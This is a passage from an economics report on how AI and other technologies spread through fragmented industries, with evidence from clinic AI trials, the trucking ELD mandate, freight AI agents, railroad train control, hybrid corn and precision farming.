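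This supports the epidemic explanation of slow diffusion. Owners in a fragmented industry may especially need such examples, since each has only one business to learn from. But the finding may not carry over to them, because a startup founder in a ten-week program has more time and reason to redesign a company than a farmer does at harvest.

### Support from a clinic network

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool there that checks a clinician's notes during the visit. The tool shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns and a red alert for serious ones. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can reject the advice.

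The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits.

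The tool did much less in the first month, when clinicians had initial training but little further encouragement. Penda found that they often left red alerts unresolved, so it appointed experienced colleagues to coach them, tracked each clinician's responses and showed them how they compared with others. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40 percent to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool. It stayed at about 40 percent among clinicians without it, whose alerts the system recorded but did not display.

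| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction with active support |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first-month reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. But Penda did not randomize the coaching. It also made the software faster during the first month, and clinicians became more used to the tool, so coaching may account for only part of the improvement. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and helped with the analysis.

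A later trial in the same network found less benefit for patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). It randomized 103 clinicians, who saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but this result was also compatible with no effect. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans.

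This trial added no incentives to use the tool. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, experts rated about 92 percent of the advice as entirely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only about 20 percent of cases. The experts judged about 4 percent of the advice to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so following all of it would not have been safe.

The AI model cost about $0.04 per patient. At that price, an independent clinic with 5,000 visits a year would pay $200. The costs of adapting the software, monitoring it and coaching staff are harder to scale down for a small clinic. Penda's clinics are small, but they share a quality team, a technology department and a records system. The results therefore show what small clinics can do with the support of a large organization, and an independent clinic might get results closer to those of the first month.

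### Few trials of agents in small firms

Large firms can test agents on their own work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a randomized trial of an AI customer service agent at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The trial covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Workers supervised the agent on the chats it could handle and answered the others themselves.

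A reliable test of whether an agent lowers an error rate from 4 to 3 percent requires roughly 5,300 tasks with the agent and 5,300 without it. A carrier that books ten loads a day would need almost three years to book that many loads, while the Alibaba workers handled as many chats in less than a day. Small firms therefore depend on tests by vendors, researchers or other firms. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) points out that firms willing to run field experiments tend to be large and well funded, which leaves smaller workplaces unstudied.

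A platform can test AI on behalf of the small businesses that sell through it. In *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report experiments in which an online retail platform added AI to seven parts of its service, such as those that help shoppers find and choose products. Sales rose by 0 to 16.3 percent, depending on where the AI was added, and smaller and newer sellers gained more. Because the platform did the technical work, the results provide little evidence about firms that must set up AI themselves.

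Two trials may provide better evidence on ordinary small firms. In *Why Don't Small Firms Adopt Analytics?* (2026), a trial registered in July 2026, Karim plans to give about 225 rural US shop owners the same analysis of their sales data in three formats and compare them with about 75 owners who receive none. One format adds in-person setup and monthly check-ins, so the trial could show how much personal support matters, though it doesn't test agents. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is running a trial in which small and medium-sized firms attend an AI workshop and some also get AI tools or help using them.

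### Industry structure and the limits of randomization

None of these experiments varied how fragmented an industry was. The soccer-ball makers all belonged to the same cluster, and the Penda clinicians all worked in the same network. Comparing firms or clinicians with and without a tool can show its effect in that setting, but not in a more concentrated industry. The same limit applies to trials of AI note-taking in US medical practices and of advice to farmers. For a direct test, researchers would have to merge firms in some randomly chosen markets and leave the others alone, which would be very hard to do.

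Researchers can't randomly assign firm size. A trial might find that an agent raises profits by 2 percent at small carriers and 5 percent at large ones. Each estimate would come from a randomized comparison, but the difference between them might come from better records or more experienced managers at the large carriers rather than from their size.

A tool may also help one firm by taking customers from another. Suppose a trial gives 50 of a city's 100 barbershops an agent that answers calls at night, and each gains two customers a day from a different shop without one. The two groups would differ by four customers a day per shop, because one group gained two and the other lost two. If all 100 shops got the agent, they might gain no customers. Trials that give a tool to only some firms can therefore overstate how much it would help a whole industry.

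Simulations can vary conditions that researchers can't change in real markets, but the results depend on how the simulated firms behave. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to make decisions for 300 simulated firms. About 84 percent used AI at the end of the simulation when they could insure against AI failures, compared with 75 percent when they could not. The simulation assumed that insurance did not change how careful firms were, so it can't show whether insurance would weaken their incentive to supervise AI.

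A more practical experiment would give the same AI tool to independent clinics in several regions and provide a shared coaching and monitoring team in only some, randomly chosen regions. If errors fell much more in the regions with a team, much of the disadvantage of being small would come from lacking support that independent owners could buy together.

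## The record in trucking

The ELD mandate is the best-documented case of a government imposing a safety technology on a fragmented industry. It also allows a comparison by firm size, because many of the largest carriers installed the devices years before the deadline, while most smaller carriers waited.

An electronic logging device (ELD) connects to a truck's engine and records when the truck is moving. Federal rules generally allow a driver 11 hours of driving after 10 hours off duty. Most drivers used to log their own hours on paper, and people in the industry often called these logs "comic books" (Lockridge, 2026, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*).

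*Effects of the ELD Mandate* (2020), a blog post by the logistics company Spot, reports that only 15 percent of carriers with 5 to 99 trucks had started adopting ELDs by mid-September 2017, three months before the deadline. Setup costs may explain part of the delay, but a driver who was paid by the mile and sometimes drove longer than the law allowed also stood to lose income by using an ELD, however cheap the device was.

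### Hours, speeding and crashes

*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compares carriers before and after the mandate. According to a University of Arkansas summary, the data cover about four million roadside inspections and every crash in the federal records, from the start of 2017 to the beginning of September 2018. The control group was eight large carriers that already had ELDs, although *ELD Mandate* (Lockridge, 2022) puts the number at seven.

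Their method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change among carriers the rule affected and subtracts the change among those it barely touched. This works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the rule.

Compliance with the limits on working hours improved after the mandate, with single-truck carriers committing 43 percent fewer hours violations. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an earlier account by the same researchers in MHL News, shows that much of the improvement came with stricter enforcement. Before the mandate, 10.6 percent of inspections of independent owner-operators found an intentional violation, such as a false log. The rate fell to 8.0 percent while enforcement was light and to 6.0 percent after April 1, 2018, when penalties for driving without an ELD increased. The researchers suggest that some drivers kept breaking the rules because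 inspectors rarely check any one driver.

But unsafe driving became more common. Single-truck carriers had 26 percent more violations such as speeding and following too closely. Scott and colleagues call this offense displacement, a criminology term for a shift from an offense that is now monitored to one that isn't. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours at 60 miles per hour would have to average more than 65 to cover the same distance in the legal 11 hours, and the ELD mandate did not penalize the extra speed.

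The researchers' earlier account gives the changes in average weekly counts between roughly the first eight months of 2017 and the same months of 2018:

| Carriers | Unsafe driving violations | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | +43.4% | +11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | +18.6% | Similar to owner-operators |
| Large carriers | +6.5% | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

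Lockridge also reports a 9 percent increase in crashes for carriers with 2 to 20 trucks. These crash figures are raw comparisons and don't show how much the mandate contributed. The journal article concludes only that small firms' crashes did not fall relative to those of large firms, and "may have increased."

2018 was a busy year for freight, so some of the rise in crashes may have come from more driving. If small carriers drove 10 percent more miles than in 2017, an 11.6 percent rise in crashes would be only about 1.5 percent per mile. The researchers adjusted for total freight shipments and the number of registered carriers, but neither measures how many miles small carriers drove. High freight rates may also have attracted inexperienced owners, who might have crashed more often with or without an ELD.

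Crashes involving large trucks also rose nationally, by 11 percent between 2017 and 2019, according to federal data cited in CDLLife's *ELD mandate only increased trucker deaths & fatal crashes, multiple studies show*. The article's title blames the mandate, but more traffic could also explain the increase. The control group helps with this problem, though eight very large carriers are an imperfect guide to what would have happened at hundreds of thousands of small ones without the mandate. For example, if the large carriers were installing automatic brakes during those months, small carriers would have looked worse by comparison even if the mandate had no effect on them.

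The study could also have missed a benefit as small as the one the Department of Transportation predicted from the mandate, which was 1,844 fewer crashes and 26 fewer deaths a year. That drop in crashes is about 0.4 percent of the roughly 450,000 large-truck crashes that police reported in 2017. It is far too small to stand out in a few months of data, so the study is better evidence against a large reduction in crashes than against a small one.

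The finding on speeding is also open to dispute. CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* quotes an analyst who found that speeding violations across the industry fell sharply in the eight months after April 1, 2018, compared with the eight months before. The analyst suggested that drivers slowed down because many ELDs come with systems that report a truck's speed to the office. But more than three months of the "before" period came after the mandate took effect, and the two periods cover different seasons. The industry-wide total could also fall while violations rose among owner-operators, who have no manager in the office to look at the speed reports.

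A stronger test would control for size by comparing small carriers that installed ELDs early with similar carriers that waited. Even then, the early adopters might have been more careful from the start. *Electronic Logging Device Compliance of Small and Medium Size Motor Carriers* (Miller, Bolumole and Schwieterman, 2020) examined how such carriers behaved before the deadline.

The evidence is strong that the mandate made small carriers follow the hours rules, fairly good that it pushed some of their drivers to rush, and weak that it caused more crashes. The study doesn't isolate the effect of fragmentation, because it compared large and small firms within the same fragmented industry.

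### Safety records and firm size

Large carriers may be safer. A National Academies review cites studies in which they comply better with safety rules despite higher driver turnover, perhaps because their routines don't depend on any one driver. But some also lease trucks together with the owners who drive them. According to the review, these owner-operators receive a higher rate to cover the cost of their trucks, which can give them more reason to break safety rules and resist measures that slow them down.

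Official records can exaggerate the difference. A federal program lets a carrier ask regulators to exclude a crash from its safety score if the carrier could not have prevented it. In the data Lockridge reports, single-truck carriers disputed 23 of their 15,935 crashes, or 0.1 percent, while carriers with more than 5,000 trucks disputed 763 of 8,291, or 9.2 percent. Large carriers also won more of their disputes.

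Scott and Balthrop found that large firms looked 25 percent safer relative to independent drivers when only at-fault crashes were counted instead of all crashes, but the at-fault count predicted future crashes no better. An owner who drives all day has little time to assemble the police report, photographs and video needed to contest a crash. A system for reporting incidents with AI agents could produce the same bias if it relied on firms to contest their own records.

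### The associations' dispute

The American Trucking Associations (ATA), whose members include large carriers, supports the mandate, while the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) has asked the government to repeal or change it. FreightWaves' *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work hours* describes their submissions to the Department of Transportation. ATA pointed out that violations such as driving too long had fallen by more than 50 percent since the mandate began. OOIDA did not dispute the improvement in compliance but argued that no data show ELDs reduce crashes.

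Both positions are broadly consistent with the study by Scott and colleagues. ATA's figure measures compliance, which improves safety only if the hours rules prevent crashes and drivers don't offset the benefit by speeding. OOIDA is right that the promised reduction in crashes hasn't shown up, but ELDs may still prevent some crashes, since a small reduction would be hard to detect.

The two associations' members also faced different costs. According to OOIDA, small businesses paid most of the $1.8 billion cost of installing the devices, which left owner-operators with less to spend on maintenance and safety equipment. Large carriers that already had ELDs could support the mandate at little extra cost, and it restrained smaller competitors that had been driving longer hours. OOIDA proposed exempting small carriers with good safety records. This would focus the rule on riskier carriers, but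 one-truck businesses have few inspections from which to judge their safety.

If speeding was the problem, one possible remedy is a device that limits a truck's speed. In Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn't reduced crashes, study reveals*, OOIDA's research foundation warned that safety advocates might use the study to argue for speed limiters. Balthrop cautioned that the devices could have unintended effects, such as frustrated drivers trying to pass slow trucks. The government has since withdrawn its proposal to require them on the grounds that trucks moving slower than surrounding traffic are a hazard, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026).

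### Regulating through ELD vendors

FMCSA could not inspect every carrier's logs, so it relied partly on the companies that make ELDs. A manufacturer tests its own device, certifies that it meets the federal requirements and registers it with the agency. Carriers must choose from the agency's list of registered devices. This lets the regulator reach small carriers without visiting them, but only if manufacturers are honest.

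*FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports allegations by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) that some vendors of electronic logging devices (ELDs) let carriers call a support line to erase driving time, and uploaded false logs during inspections. Some logs showed trucks traveling at up to 130 miles per hour, which made driving time look shorter.

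Cheating extended beyond the smallest carriers. CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026) describes sworn statements by drivers at Extra Mile International, a 200-truck fleet, that an ELD vendor routinely edited logs to give them extra hours. Two of the devices FMCSA revoked that May shared an address and ownership with the ELD in those allegations. A vendor that sells under several names may therefore stay in business after losing one listing.

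The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an organization of inspectors and regulators, found that fleets cited for tampering with electronic logging devices had a 56 percent higher rate of reportable crashes than other fleets. A fleet willing to falsify its logs may take other risks too, so the tampering may not account for the whole difference.

The ELD market shows the risk of relying on vendors as gatekeepers. A carrier that wants to cheat will look for a vendor willing to help, and self-certification makes it easy for new vendors to enter, so competition among many small vendors can weaken enforcement. A few large vendors with reputations to protect might be easier to regulate, although a fault in one vendor's product would affect more trucks.

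Overdrive's *FMCSA moves against non-compliant ELDs* (2025) reports that FMCSA announced stricter vetting in December 2025 to keep non-compliant devices from getting on the list. The agency did not require testing by an independent body. Canada requires such testing, and Transport Canada's *List of electronic logging devices* has 106 certified entries.

Published counts of revoked devices don't always agree. FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* counts 38 revocations in 2025, over 80 percent more than in 2024. FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* (2026) counts 27 removals in the first months of 2026. Twenty-three of these came in two batches in February or later, leaving four for the rest of the period. But Heavy Duty Trucking's *Are You Using One of These Revoked ELDs?* (2026) counted eight in two weeks of January, two of which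 FMCSA had already reinstated.

The largest removal came on November 12, 2026, when FMCSA revoked 121 devices and vendors voluntarily withdrew another 12. Some reports count only the revocations, while others give the combined total of 133. Either figure is more than three times the total for all of 2025. These counts don't show how many trucks had to change devices, because a single model might be in ten trucks or 10,000.

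A revocation penalizes the vendor by taking away its customers, but it also burdens those customers. Under FMCSA's instructions, carriers must stop using a revoked device at once, go back to paper logs or logging software, and install a listed device within about 60 days. Overdrive's *FMCSA's ELD registry cleanup* explains that the agency encourages inspectors not to cite drivers for using the revoked device during this period. After that, inspectors treat a truck still using the device as having no ELD, and FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) warns that they may order the driver off the road.

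Suppose choosing and learning a new ELD takes ten hours of an owner's time, worth $500, and each replacement costs $200. Switching then costs a one-truck carrier $700 and a 100-truck carrier $205 per truck. An owner who chose the old device in good faith pays as much as one who chose it to cheat. If the vendor fixes the faults, FMCSA will list the device again, possibly after the vendor's customers have paid for another.

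ATA and OOIDA both supported the November removals, according to *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals* (Guthrie, 2026), and both want better certification. ATA's plan, published that month, calls for independent testing. ATA believes FMCSA could carry out three of the plan's six recommendations fairly quickly without new regulations.

A broader revision of the ELD rules has moved slowly. FMCSA asked for comments in 2022, and FreightWaves' *FMCSA pumps the brakes on new trucking regulations* reports that the agency postponed the formal proposal from June 2025 to May 2026. The July 2026 federal agenda set a new target of November, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging*. *FMCSA's Barrs* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that in late October the agency's administrator, Derek Barrs, was still describing changes to ELD oversight as something regulators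 were considering.

The mandate looks secure. In September 2026, Trucksafe reported that FMCSA had refused to let a drivers' group use paper logs, because Congress had required ELDs and the group had not shown that paper would be as safe. Trucks from before model year 2000 remain exempt, which gives owners who dislike ELDs a reason to keep old trucks running.

### AI agents for booking and dispatch

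Freight brokers, which match shippers' loads with carriers, have been among the most visible users of AI agents in trucking. C.H. Robinson, the largest US broker, reported in 2025 that its AI agents had performed more than three million shipping tasks, including price quotes and orders. HappyRobot, a startup, sells voice agents that can answer a carrier's call about a load, check the carrier's details and negotiate a price within limits the broker sets.

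A one-truck carrier may therefore deal with a broker's AI agent without having adopted one itself. The agent may handle thousands of negotiations a day, so the broker can test which offers carriers accept. The carrier's owner may be negotiating from a truck stop with an hour left to find a load.

Suppose a broker's agent gets carriers to accept $20 less per load. An owner-driver who hauls 200 loads a year would lose $4,000. If the driver's own agent recovered half of that, it would be worth $2,000 a year even if it saved no time, which is more than the $1,720 total cost of the subscription in the earlier example. But much of the gain would come from the broker, so small carriers could adopt agents quickly without making freight much cheaper to move.

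A large fleet can connect an agent to its dispatch system and give the agent access to the company's contracts and every truck's location and maintenance record. Smaller carriers are more likely to buy a service that searches online load boards, contacts brokers and prepares invoices. Reliable data on adoption by fleet size are scarce. The Census survey groups firms by employees and industry rather than by number of trucks, and vendors' counts of calls or tasks don't show how many carriers use their products.

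The ELD mandate may have made dispatch agents easier for small carriers to use. An agent that books a load needs the number of hours the driver may still drive, which an ELD already records digitally. Without the mandate, a vendor would have to persuade many owners to install a device before its agent could plan a legal trip. But the agent relies on the log being accurate, so if someone has erased three hours of driving, it may book a load for a driver who should be resting.

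The pressure to speed could also carry over to AI dispatch. An agent that fills every legal hour leaves no time for traffic or a slow warehouse, which gives the driver more reason to rush. Large carriers can compare thousands of planned trips with actual ones and add time where drivers regularly run late. A small carrier would need its vendor to do this, or a driver willing to reject the agent's schedule.

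### Who can operate a driverless truck

Driverless trucks entered commercial service through large or specialized operations. Aurora Innovation began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a human driver in spring 2025. Its first customers were Uber Freight, which arranges loads for shippers, and Hirschbach Motor Lines, a large carrier. Kodiak Robotics supplied its system to Atlas Energy Solutions, which used driverless trucks to carry sand on private roads in the West Texas oil fields.

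The contracts differ in who owns the truck. Aurora initially operated its own trucks and customers paid it to move freight, so it was both vendor and carrier. It planned to have carriers own the trucks and pay for the automated driver by the mile. Atlas already owned the trucks that used Kodiak's system.

Paying by the mile removes part of the fixed cost, but a carrier still needs an expensive truck, trained maintenance staff and someone to help if the truck stops beside a highway. It also needs enough freight on a route the system can handle. A ten-truck carrier running between the same two warehouses every day may be a better customer than a 200-truck carrier whose trips change each week. The adoption threshold for driverless trucks may therefore depend more on freight per route than on fleet size. Small carriers might reach it by sharing terminals and support, or by hauling trailers between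 a driverless route and the final customer.

Owner-drivers face a different problem, because driving is a large part of what they sell. Suppose an owner earns 70 cents a mile after paying for the truck and fuel, and an automated driver costs 60 cents. Over 100,000 miles, the owner's income falls from $70,000 to $10,000. The owner could make up some of the loss by running the truck for more hours, and could also take another job. But competition among owners of driverless trucks would probably push freight rates down. A small carrier that can afford the technology may still earn too little from it to stay in business.

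Federal rules for carriers that operate automated trucks were also delayed. FMCSA had moved the planned date of its proposal from December 2024 to May 2026. Sidley, a law firm, counted 15 planned federal rules on automated vehicles in the 2026 agenda, including rules from the agency that regulates vehicle makers.

### Minimum insurance

Federal law partly addresses the judgment-proof problem by requiring carriers to have insurance. Most for-hire interstate carriers of ordinary freight need at least $750,000 of liability coverage, and carriers of some hazardous materials need up to $5 million. The $750,000 minimum took effect in 1985 and has not risen since. Adjusted for inflation, it would now be more than $2 million.

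In the earlier example, a small carrier with $200,000 in assets faced a possible crash causing $2 million in harm. With the minimum coverage, the insurer and the carrier could together pay $950,000, leaving victims with $1.05 million in unpaid losses. Raising the minimum would reduce that gap, but the extra premium per truck would probably be higher for new and small carriers, because insurers can learn little from their records.

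Insurance encourages care only if premiums reflect how a carrier behaves. The University of Arkansas notes that unsafe driving violations can raise a carrier's premiums and lead safety-conscious shippers to take their business elsewhere. This gives an owner some reason not to make up for lost hours by speeding. But because there are few inspections per truck, the penalty may come long after the unsafe driving, or not at all.

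### Train control on the railroads

Freight rail is a concentrated industry that can be compared with trucking, although railroads had to install a much more complicated technology. Positive train control (PTC) automatically slows or stops a train that is about to pass a stop signal or exceed certain speed limits. Congress ordered it in October 2008, a month after a commuter train passed a red signal in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The order covered passenger railroads and the largest freight railroads' main lines that carry passengers or certain dangerous chemicals.

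Fewer decision makers did not mean faster adoption:

| Stage | ELDs in trucking | PTC on railroads |
|---|---|---|
| Congress orders the technology | July 2012 | October 2008 |
| Original deadline for use | December 2017 | December 2015 |
| Later deadlines | December 2019 for trucks with older recorders | December 2018, with extensions to December 2020 |
| Time from law to full requirement | About 7.5 years | About 12 years |

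A trucker could buy an electronic logging device (ELD) for a few hundred dollars and plug it in, but the railroads had to build much of their positive train control (PTC) system. Freight railroads spent more than $10 billion on PTC. They had to map their tracks, equip locomotives and install radios along thousands of miles of line. Because locomotives often run on other companies' tracks, each railroad's equipment also had to work with the others'.

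Concentration helped with that last task. The four largest US freight railroads jointly owned a company that acquired radio frequencies for PTC, and the industry developed common technical standards. A competitive firm tends to ignore this kind of network benefit, but a few large firms can agree to share it. Hundreds of thousands of carriers could not have negotiated such a system among themselves and would have needed a vendor, an association or the government to set the standard.

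Concentration also gave the railroads bargaining power. As the 2015 deadline for installing positive train control approached, several large railroads warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some chemicals on lines without it, since running those trains would be illegal. Congress extended the deadline that October. In trucking, the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association tried to stop the electronic logging device mandate in the courts and in Congress, but failed. No single trucking company could have caused comparable disruption by refusing to operate.

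During the delay, two Amtrak trains derailed in accidents that federal investigators concluded PTC would have prevented. The derailment in Philadelphia in May 2015 killed eight people, and the one in Washington State in December 2017 killed three. Both were passenger trains, so the accidents show the danger of operating without PTC, not how freight railroads behaved.

By December 29, 2020, positive train control was operating on all 57,536 miles of track where the law required it. The Federal Railroad Administration had only about 40 railroads to oversee, so it could review each one's safety plan and certify its system. In trucking, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration let manufacturers certify their own electronic logging devices, and it was still removing noncompliant devices nearly nine years after the mandate began.

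## The record in farming

In the 1930s, the US had millions of corn growers, and they had no legal deadline for changing their seed. Growers in the best corn country still replaced most of theirs in about four years, while the railroads, which were far fewer and did have a deadline, took 12 years to install train control.

### Hybrid corn

Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines. Seed companies began selling it on a large scale in the early 1930s, and it yielded roughly 15 to 20 percent more than open-pollinated corn. Some regions switched much earlier and faster than others. To explain why, Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, summarized each region's history with three numbers: a start date, a speed and a ceiling, the share of corn land that farmers eventually planted with hybrids.

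The numbers come from fitting an S-shaped curve, P = K/(1 + e^−(a + bt)). P is the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrids, t is the number of years since the start, K is the ceiling, b is the speed and a sets the level at the start. Griliches dated a region's start to when hybrids reached 10 percent of its corn acreage. Hybrids go from 12 to 88 percent of the ceiling in four years at a speed of 1, and in eight years at a speed of 0.5. According to Stokey's *Technology Diffusion* (2020), the data covered 132 districts in 31 states, and the curve explained more than 90 percent of the variation in every case.

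Start dates depended mostly on suppliers. A hybrid bred for Iowa might fail in Alabama, where the growing season, insects and diseases were different, so each area needed its own hybrids. Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois reached 10 percent in 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia did so only after 1948. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) found that seed companies went first to areas with a lot of corn, where they could expect to sell the most. Public experiment stations did some of the breeding. Those in Minnesota and Wisconsin began early, which is partly why hybrids spread north faster than south. Most southern stations produced little of importance until the mid-1940s, so many southern farmers started late because nobody had yet bred seed worth buying for their area.

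How quickly farmers adopted hybrid corn, and how much of their corn land they eventually planted with it, depended on how much they stood to gain. If hybrids raise yields by 20 percent, a farm with 50 acres of corn at 40 bushels an acre gains 400 bushels a year, while a farm with 15 acres at 20 bushels an acre gains 60. The first farmer has more reason to switch and can see the difference sooner. By 1959, farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted nearly all their corn land with hybrids. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, they stopped at about 30 to 60 percent because the seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land.

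Hybrid corn is the main example of fragmentation not slowing adoption. Seed companies and experiment stations paid the fixed cost of adapting the product, much like the vendor in the earlier subscription example. Farmers could also start small, and almost none in Iowa planted their whole crop with hybrids the first time.

Tractors spread much more slowly through the same fragmented industry. Manufacturers introduced them in 1910, few farmers bought one before 1920, and adoption was still rising in the 1950s. Stokey summarizes research by Manuelli and Seshadri that explains the delay by comparing the full costs of tractors and horses, including labor. Wages stayed flat until the mid-1930s, so farmers had less to gain from a machine that saved labor. Since farming was fragmented throughout, its structure can't explain why one technology took a few years to spread and the other decades.

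Griliches's data don't show whether a few giant corn companies would have switched faster. Corn acreage per farm helped explain both how fast farmers adopted hybrid seed and what share of corn acreage it eventually reached. Farmers on poor corn land were often poor themselves, so it is hard to tell whether adoption was held back by low profits or by a lack of money or education. Griliches thought the western Plains pointed to low profits, because farmers there were not especially poor but still adopted slowly.

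### Precision farming by farm size

Precision farming tools help farmers tailor their treatment to each part of a field. Yield monitors map how much each part produces, and variable-rate equipment changes the amount of seed, fertilizer or pesticide it applies as it moves. Autosteer uses satellite signals to steer a tractor or harvester, usually with a driver in the cab.

The most recent US Department of Agriculture (USDA) figures by farm size, which Lacy and colleagues report, are for 2023:

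| Technology | Small family farms | Large-scale family farms |
|---|---|---|
| Yield monitors, yield maps or soil maps | 13% | 68% |
| Autosteer | 9% | 70% |
| Variable-rate equipment | 5% | 45% |
| Wearable sensors for livestock | 1% | 12% |

Midsize farms were in between, at 52 percent for autosteer and 32 percent for variable-rate equipment. The first three rows cover farms that harvested crops, and the last covers farms that sold livestock.

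Large farms were five to twelve times as likely as small ones to use these tools, while in the British business surveys, large firms were only about twice as likely as the smallest to use AI. Precision equipment costs far more than a chatbot and is more useful to a farmer with more acres. Farms that barely operate as businesses also lower the adoption rate for small farms. Only 5 percent of retirement farms, for example, used yield monitors or maps.

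Adoption looks much further along when measured by land. The USDA Economic Research Service estimates that farmers used autosteer on 5.3 percent of corn acres in 2001 and 58 percent in 2016. If the ceiling is 100 percent, adoption grew at a speed of about 0.21 on Griliches's scale, which means it would take 19 years to go from 12 to 88 percent. Hybrid seed spread more than four times as fast in the best corn districts.

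The difference in profit is a likely reason. The USDA Economic Research Service used surveys from 1996 to 2013 to estimate how much precision tools raised profit, adjusting for large corn farms' tendency to be more profitable and quicker to adopt. On a corn farm of average size, the estimated gain in operating profit was almost 3 percent for mapping, 2.5 percent for guidance and 1.1 percent for variable-rate equipment, according to AgNet West. A farm with $60,000 in operating profit would gain about $1,500 a year from guidance, which is easy to miss in a year of bad weather or falling prices.

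Farms also adopt these tools for reasons other than profit. In the 2023 data, 64 percent of farms with autosteer said they adopted it partly to reduce fatigue, and 50 percent partly to save labor time. Twenty-one percent of farms with autosteer and 33 percent of those with yield monitors or maps said one reason was that the technology came with the machine. In those cases the manufacturer made part of the decision. Small farms may get the same tools later by buying used machines.

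The share of all farms using any precision practice fell from 27 percent in 2023 to 22 percent in 2025, according to the USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025). In Iowa it fell from 54 to 42 percent. RFD-TV's *Southern Farmers Expand Online Buying, Reassess Precision Ag Tools* links the decline to tighter profit margins. Farmers can easily cancel a mapping service, but they are unlikely to stop using autosteer on a tractor they already own, so some of the drop may come from differences in who answered or how they understood the question. Over the same period, the share of farms buying supplies online rose from 32 to 50 percent, so farmers were not turning away from technology in general.

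### Hiring a contractor

Farmers can use expensive equipment without buying it by hiring others to do the machinery work, which the Government of Ontario's *Guide to custom farmwork and short-term equipment rental* (2025) calls custom farm work. In the United States, the contractor is often the dealer that sells the farmer fertilizer and pesticides.

If a precision sprayer costs $60,000 a year to own, a farmer who covers 400 acres with it pays $150 an acre. A contractor who covers 30,000 acres pays $2, plus the cost of an operator and of travel between farms. When farmers hire a contractor, the adoption threshold applies to the contractor's total acreage instead of the individual farm's.

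*2025 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey* (Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2025) covers 93 dealers who serve growers of field crops. The dealers themselves applied 78 percent of the fertilizer they sold and 51 percent of the crop protection products, such as weedkillers. They used autosteer on 85 percent of the acres where they applied crop protection products, and variable-rate maps on 37 percent. A survey that asks farmers what equipment they use could miss some of the technology dealers use on their fields.

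*The Custom Service Industry's Role in Precision Agriculture Adoption* (Fausti, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) concludes from earlier research that contractors need enough customers nearby to pay for equipment and staff. Counties with mostly small and medium-sized farms have fewer customers and fewer skilled workers. In one survey the paper cites, 60 percent of dealers took at least two months to fill a precision farming job. A small farm surrounded by large ones may therefore find a contractor more easily than one surrounded by other small farms.

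A small farm may also pay more per acre for similar services. Fausti and colleagues cite an estimate that farms with under 400 acres of cropland pay 1.6 to 2.7 times as much per acre as farms with over 1,200 acres. A contractor spends about as long driving to a 40-acre job as to a 400-acre one, so the smaller job takes more travel time per acre. Inspectors have the same problem with small trucking firms.

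The dealers are becoming larger. In 2005, 36 percent of respondents to the dealer survey worked for a company with at least six stores. That share rose to about half in 2015 and more than half by 2025. If dealers bring AI agents to small farms, fewer and fewer companies may choose the software for an industry that remains fragmented.

### Robots, driverless tractors and AI advice

Milking robots are among the most established farm robots. The cow walks into a stall, and the machine cleans the udder, attaches the cups and records the milk. In 2023, 19 percent of large-scale dairy farms used them, and 77 percent of all farms with the robots gave saving labor as a reason. One robot typically costs $150,000 to $250,000 and serves about 60 cows. A farm can buy one for 60 cows or ten for 600, so the technology depends less on scale than a cement kiln does. But a 60-cow farm has to borrow a large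 sum for its only robot, and has no other to milk the herd if that one breaks down.

Camera-guided sprayers detect weeds and spray only where they find them. Deere, the largest US maker of farm machinery, said that customers used its See & Spray system on more than a million acres in 2024. By Deere's own estimate, they saved an average of 59 percent of their herbicide, though savings depend on how weedy a field is. Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer found that only 4 percent of dealers offered machine-vision weed detection in early 2025, but another 19 percent planned to within three years.

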